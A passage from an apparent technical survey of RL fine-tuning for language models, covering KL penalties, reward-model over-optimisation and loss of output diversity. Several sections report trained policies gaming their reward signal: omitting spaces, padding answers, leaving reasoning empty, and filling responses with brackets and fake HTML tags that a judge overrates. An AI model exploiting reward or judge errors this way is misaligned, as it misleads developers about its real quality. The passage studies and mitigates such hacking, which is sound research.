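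Other experiments suggest that whether the penalty helps depends on how stable the run is without it. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, using text from the current policy, and it did best with no penalty. In asynchronous training on number puzzles, with text up to 20 updates old, runs without a penalty were unstable. Adding one with $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised them, using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without the penalty.

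*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about videos easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a $\beta$ of just 0.0001 prevented this. If the penalty was GRPO's usual $k_3$ in the loss, there is a plausible explanation for why such a small $\beta$ was enough. The reward's push on a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to the token's current probability $\pi_i$, so it fades as the token becomes rare. The penalty's average pull on the same logit is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref},i} - \pi_i)$, which does not fade. For a token with a reference probability of 0.2 and an advantage of −1 relative to the average, the two balance at a probability of about 0.00002. The penalty would therefore barely slow ordinary learning, but it would keep the token's probability from falling to zero. With $k_1$ in the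 reward, the pull fades along with the probability, so a $\beta$ this small would do almost nothing.

### Why learned reward models are a different case

Without a penalty, the ideal policy trained against an accurate checker always writes correct answers, as the developers wanted, though it may write only one kind. If a reward model replaces the checker, the ideal policy always writes the highest-scoring response. Among the enormous number of possible responses, that is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for the penalty, which was meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The next section covers how well it does so.

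Training with a checker also tends to stop by itself, because once the policy always solves a prompt, its responses all get the same reward and the prompt no longer produces updates. A reward model almost never scores all the responses equally, so without a penalty the policy keeps changing until the run ends.

Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation and that the penalty therefore matters less for them. But checkers have gaps too. Before Ivison and colleagues repaired their terminal tasks, a language-model judge found that 76% of them had checks too weak to ensure a correct solution. In the visual-spatial experiments, the policy learned to leave its reasoning section empty because the reward checked only the format and the answer.

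The KL penalty is still standard in training against learned reward models. *Regularization*, Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, says that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty towards a reference model. REINFORCE++ (Hu et al., 2025) is one example. GLM-5's published reason for removing the penalty applies to its reasoning stage. A later stage trains on a mix of rules, trained reward models and language-model judges, and the report warns that the trained reward models are easier to exploit than the judges.

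Few experiments have directly tested dropping the penalty with a learned reward model. The APA experiment did, but it measured success by the reward model's own score, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting the reward model. A better test would train the same policy with and without the penalty and have people compare the responses. Until someone does this with current models, a small penalty seems the safer choice for RLHF, because setting $\beta$ too high visibly slows the rise in reward, while setting it too low may make the responses worse even as the reward curve looks excellent.

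## When the reward model's score rises and quality falls

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training that favours high scores therefore selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality, and stronger selection gives the errors more weight.

In the simplest case, the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality in this case. If a response scores $s$ points above average, its quality is above average by

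$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The policy's quality rises half as much as its score, but it keeps rising however long training lasts. So this kind of noise can explain disappointing results but not falling quality. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers even after the extra text stops improving them.

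### An experiment with a simulated judge

Measuring this effect takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

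With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't be right at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

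The PPO curve peaks where its derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero, which gives $\log d = a/b - 1$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak is at $d \approx 10.3$, a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 106$ nats.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 | 84% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.92 | 94% |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 | 100% |
| 200 | 14.1 | 2.90 | 94% |
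| 400 | 20.0 | 2.03 | 65% |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses only about 5% of the gain. But the peak's location is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to about 403, so a KL limit copied from another project could be far too high or too low.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ under PPO and almost the same $a$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Using four times as many comparisons also helped substantially, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since one might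 expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings, and a newer experiment described below conflicts with it.

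KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, while PPO needs a much larger one for the same improvement. Some of PPO's changes to the policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though PPO's peak gold score is somewhat higher.

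### How much drift the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that

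$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. With $K$ nats, a policy can pick roughly the best of $e^K$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. The other limit comes from the comparisons, because $M$ pairs cover at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about the rest. With well-chosen pairs, a policy can get within a constant factor of the bound, so the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, ignoring constants.

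To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 8,192, and tilting, which reweights sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the ideal policy from the first section. They did not train any policies with PPO. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached.

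A linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95–96% when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. A linear fit in $\log M$ did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while one in $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 72–80%. The results are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

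If the theory is also right about the budget, $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 9%. The formula isn't suitable for setting a PPO budget directly, because PPO uses KL so inefficiently that it often needs far more than the 12.6 nats that $\log M$ gives for 300,000 comparisons. The theory still suggests that a much larger dataset would not make it safe for the policy to drift much further.

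This theory does not predict that quality will fall. The proofs use an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons give no information about it. With such a proxy, raising the budget above $\log(pM)$ doesn't improve quality, but it doesn't reduce it either. A trained network, however, often gives high scores to responses unlike any in its data, and several of the remedies below try to stop the policy from exploiting those scores.

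### Two over-optimised summarisers

Huang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter Reddit summarisers with four random seeds. Two of the runs ended with a KL divergence of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, which at $\beta = 0.05$ meant penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points. Even after these penalties, the two runs had a higher net reward, the quantity that training maximises, than the other two. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

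The summaries show why, since one policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With at most 53 tokens per summary, 85 nats is at least 1.6 nats per token, so the policy typically made each token about five times as likely as the reference model did.

Huang and colleagues describe this problem only for their smallest models, whose reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of pairs. That disagreement alone could have lowered the win rates, but it would not explain the missing spaces. Other seeds gave good results with the same settings, including the same $\beta$, so one good run does not show that a KL coefficient is safe.

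### Longer answers

Over-optimisation can be harder to spot than this, because often the responses just get longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from PPO came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, grouped the responses into 20-token length bands, and calculated how much the reward had risen within each band. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding responses only for being close to a target length.

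| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the WebGPT dataset, 98% of the rise in reward came from writing longer answers. Training with a reward for length worked about as well as training with the learned reward model on all three datasets, according to language-model judges.

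Any preference these judges have for long answers can explain at most part of the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. So training on length also improved something other than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the easiest way to write more was to add detail. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

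In Huang and colleagues' experiments, PPO's summaries beat the SFT model's at every length, so length alone did not explain the improvement. This result may depend on the task, since a summary of at most 53 tokens has little room to grow.

Direct ways of shortening answers had drawbacks. Tripling the KL coefficient on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the new policy won only 45% of comparisons with the standard one. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation gave an average of 128 tokens and a 49% win rate on WebGPT, but the win rate on dialogue was only 41%. Penalizing length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

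Changing the reward model seems more promising. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with response length. One fix balanced the training pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. This removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 with accuracy at 62.5%.

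Removing the length bias would still leave other errors to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and two similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell in the same way, and Gao's PPO formula fitted the win rates. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still fell. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

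### Could a rare, enormous error defeat the penalty?

The KL penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the starting policy on average. If the reward model extremely overrates a few responses, the policy can produce them occasionally and get a large reward while hardly moving. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible whenever the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Then for any reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is a policy that reaches that reward within that limit, though its true quality may be no better than the starting policy's.

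Suppose the probability of a reward model error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy that raises this share to 1% gains about 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 in just one response in 10,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.002 nats, and the quality of the other 9,999 responses is unchanged. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

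The problem also appears in the closed-form solution, whose normalising constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite however large the KL coefficient $\beta$ is, so the objective has no best policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the ideal policy's true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper limit.

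They then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, while scores of random token sequences were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.02 points. A better search might find worse cases. A language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible responses, so the reward model's errors can't be truly heavy-tailed, but they could behave that way over the range that matters.

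The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists. Policy-gradient training reinforces responses the policy samples, and a run of a million episodes would probably never sample a one-in-a-billion response. The policy could still move toward such a response in steps if the intermediate responses also score well.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao's gold scores should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so that the features a policy exaggerates to raise its score also make its responses worse. Strong selection can also fail to improve quality when errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but is noisy on mediocre ones. The highest scores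 then go to mediocre responses that happen to have large positive errors, and strong selection brings quality back to average.

So the theorem probably doesn't describe today's over-optimisation. But it does show that a small KL divergence alone doesn't prove a policy is safe, and it gives a reason to limit the reward for any one response.

### Several reward models instead of one

If several reward models make different mistakes, comparing their scores should reveal a response that only one of them overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

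Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another response 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.2. The second response has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, only because one model's score is wrong. Using the minimum score instead ranks the first response higher, 0.9 against 0.1. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean, with $\lambda = 0.5$, also ranks the first response higher, 1.0 against −0.8.

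Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation entirely, even at $n = 12{,}500$. With PPO, these two methods only reduced it. Preventing the rest took a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

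The minimum raises a problem that the mean does not. As explained in the first section, the Bradley-Terry loss lets each reward model add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one model's scores happen to be 5 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model and the rest have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero:

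$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

One experiment tested how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. For each of three model sizes, researchers pretrained five language models with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models of a given size for a task were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about text from a policy optimised against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models.

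Neither kind of ensemble removed errors shared by all its members. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Because the members had all learned from the same preference data, adding more seeds could not correct its biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one favoured by the members' average reward, which is the right policy only if their errors average out to zero.

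Ensembles also take more memory and compute than a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network, and under PPO this reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. However, the three layers share all their pretraining and most of their fine-tuning, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest they would also share many errors.

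### Limiting what a high score can earn

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward and leaves the reward model alone. It compares each response with $m$ reference responses to the same prompt and uses

$$r' = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref},j})\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is the average probability that people would prefer the new response to a reference response. A response that scores the same as the references gets a reward of 0.50, and one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.95. Another 3 points add less than 0.05, so training pushes the policy only weakly toward extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. The reward depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels.

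A limit like this also rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that changes 1% of its responses can raise its average reward by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues warn that a bounded reward is wrong when the true value of outcomes can be extreme. Capped rewards, for example, would give a trading system no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. This seems a minor concern for chat replies.

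The sigmoid preserves the reward model's ranking against any single reference, so a response that the reward model overrates still gets a higher reward than a better one. GRPO also partly undoes the sigmoid's compression of high scores, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences between those scores again. A bounded reward therefore works better with an algorithm that omits this division.

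*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on drift, because a reshaped reward still fails under very aggressive optimisation, and optimising less doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable.

### Looking for flatter peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that many reward-model errors are narrow peaks, where a small change in the text causes a large change in the score. True quality should rarely change so abruptly, so they subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective. This steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

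To calculate this penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the size of the move. In one maths experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating text.

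One experiment compared the method with others on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and later judged the policies. The table gives win rates over reference responses for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with the strength of each method tuned separately.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
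| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The second and third rows come close to the missing test described in the previous section, but with an AI judge instead of people. The KL penalty helped at all three sizes, even though every run used early stopping. This conflicts with Gao's finding that the penalty is no better than early stopping. The difference may be because Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping limits each update and may already act as a mild penalty. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in their runs.

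Reference resets replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. Each reset multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so in theory $i$ rounds are equivalent to a single round with a weaker penalty of $\beta/i$. On Reddit summaries, however, resets did better than any fixed $\beta$. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, they raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a separate gold reward model. Within each round, the gradient shrank after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell with it. This supports the link between flat peaks and accurate scores. On instructions, the resets gave no consistent benefit.

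The most dramatic failure came in a test with a language-model judge, which was given the correct answer to each school maths problem and rated the policy's response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the responses filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly.

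Ackermann and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and it covers only sharp errors in the reward model. A reward model that slightly raises the score for each extra sentence has a smooth error, so the method may not correct a bias towards length. They warn that it could even steer the policy towards flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

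### Fresh labels and stopping early

Training the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses corrects its errors on the kind of text the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. In the example where $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10.3$, four stages would add 4.3 points to a peak of 3.1. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and uses the formula at short distances, where it is least reliable. Ziegler and colleagues' early attempt at online labelling, described above, had mixed results.

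Stopping early needs no new labels for the reward model, but a team still has to find where quality peaks. It can save the policy at several distances from the reference model, have people compare samples from each, and keep the best. Spacing the saved policies evenly in $d$ makes sense because the formulas use the square root of the KL divergence. If several policies are about equally good, the flat top of Gao's curve is a reason to take the earliest. The KL limit found this way applies only to that combination of algorithm, reward model and task. The two failed runs in Huang and colleagues' project are a reason to check each new seed as well.

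Some teams save money by using a second reward model to compare responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model selected responses, others built from the same pretrained network overestimated the quality of those responses. Using larger models did not eliminate the overestimation. A second reward model is therefore a better check if it comes from a different pretraining run and, preferably, was trained on different preference data.

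## How the variety of responses shrinks

After reinforcement learning, a language model tends to answer a prompt in fewer ways. Some of this narrowing is intended, since training should remove bad responses. But the model can also lose good responses, sometimes before training has established how good they are.

### Why probability concentrates

The policy learns only from text it has sampled, so common responses get more updates than rare ones. Suppose it writes response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A and B get a reward of 1 and C gets 0, so the average reward is 0.9. If each response has its own logit, the expected change in that logit is proportional to the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which is 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. C becomes rarer, as intended, but A also becomes more likely relative to B, although the two are equally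 good.

Chance has a similar effect. If a batch happens to contain several As and no Bs, the update can make B rarer in the next batch. Once B's probability has fallen to one in 10,000, the policy will hardly ever write it, so training has few opportunities to make it more likely again.

The ideal policy is narrow too when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores 0.5 higher, the closed-form solution makes the higher-scoring response $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as likely, or about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.05$. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer it only 62% of the time. This narrowing results from the objective, whether or not the developers want it. In premature collapse, by contrast, the policy loses responses that the ideal policy would have kept.

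### How researchers measure variety

The entropy at one position in a text is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and certainty gives 0. Training programs usually average this over the policy's own responses. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. On the policy's own unmodified samples it is roughly $e^H$, so an entropy of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

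Both numbers describe tokens, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes token-level diversity from the diversity of whole outputs. A policy that chooses at random between synonyms has high entropy even though it expresses the same idea every time. Entropy averages only 0.0035 nats per token when the first word selects one of two equally likely, very different 200-token essays and the rest is fixed. Researchers therefore also sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their wording or meaning.

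### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "pattern collapse" for a failure that occurred while training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese assistant with PPO and a learned reward model. The policy came to rely on particular patterns that earned unusually high scores. The loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be correspondingly better.

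The problem did not show in the reward curve because the policy was exploiting the reward model that produced the scores. When the scores and human judgements diverged, response length and KL divergence from the SFT model rose markedly, and perplexity fell markedly. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail. However, response length and perplexity changed in similar ways early in all the runs, including the stable ones, so an early change in either does not prove collapse.

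The team then tested common stabilising techniques, mostly on a subset of its Chinese data.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No improvement over plain PPO |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable, but signs of later collapse |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
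| Entropy bonus | Stable only with careful tuning |
| Probability ratios measured from the reference model, plus a KL penalty | More stable still, but a worse final policy |
| Different PPO clipping ranges | Little effect |
| Value model started from the reward model or the SFT model | Similar final results |
| Training the value model before the policy | More stable |
| Policy started without SFT | Severe loss of language ability |

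Looser reward clipping raised scores late in training but did not improve human evaluations. Some techniques also interfered with one another, particularly changes to the advantages and to the value loss.

The PPO-max recipe normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then adds a KL penalty for each token. It initialises the value model from the reward model and trains it before the policy. It also clips gradients and the value loss, keeps a small store of sampled text, and mixes in pretraining loss. With these settings, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

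On English prompts testing harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. With GPT-4 as judge, the English model's losses to ChatGPT on harmlessness fell from 45% to 24%, and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%. These comparisons don't measure how much each ingredient of PPO-max contributed. Zheng and colleagues judged the ingredients mainly by training curves and say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

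In later work, the KL penalty is still standard with learned reward models, and Yuan and colleagues, too, train the value model first. Starting from an SFT model has proved less essential with verifiable rewards, and several teams now use those rewards to train pretrained models directly.

### Better on new prompts, less varied on each one

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they used existing models and added a test in which each prompt asked for several connected steps.

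PPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, according to GPT-4. On news articles, the win rates of all three methods fell by similar amounts, so PPO did not generalise better by that measure. On the multi-step instructions, PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and used a classifier to find contradictions between summaries. PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, but the contradiction measure showed no similar drop. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model without causing this second effect, so the reward model alone cannot explain it.

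The team found no clear loss of variety in instruction following, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and PPO made the responses longer. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 reduced the variety of summaries and generally made them worse, although in theory a larger $\beta$ should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. The cause may be the optimisation, for example noise from a penalty that outweighs the score, but the experiment did not test this.

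Most of the loss of variety sometimes happens in training stages other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a share of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

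| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think model's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, which probably explains the early drop. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version and recovered some of the lost variety by training on more diverse data. Neither model was trained by reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, so these results don't contradict those of Kirk and colleagues. They show that a team should measure variety before reinforcement learning starts.

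Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the drop in variety came from losing wrong answers and how much came from correct answers becoming more alike. When they compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models both won over 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model, but their stories were 63% less varied. The stories' wording became more diverse even as their meanings converged, so counting distinct phrases would have missed the loss.

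### Entropy collapse with verifiable rewards

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. A simple formula fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy:

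$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when the entropy falls to zero. For example, if $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. For one model family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with typical errors of about one percentage point.

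The explanation starts with how a small update changes the entropy. If $\Delta z_v$ is the change in token $v$'s logit, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v \mid s),\; \Delta z_v\big)$$

If the policy is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising the second's by 0.1 increases it by about as much. Policy-gradient updates raise the logits of tokens with positive advantages. In these runs, those tokens usually already had high probability, so the entropy kept falling.

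Researchers dispute how well this describes ordinary training. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the changes in entropy, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations and suggests this may be because the optimisers used in practice break the theory's assumption of plain gradient descent. The fitted curve also doesn't prove that falling entropy limits accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly early in training and slowly later, so they would be closely correlated even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training on previously generated text have shown different patterns.

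### Is the objective built to lose variety?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal policy under the usual objective is often narrow. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model, so an answer that was 15 times rarer than the other stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ concentrates probability on the higher-reward answer, as described above.

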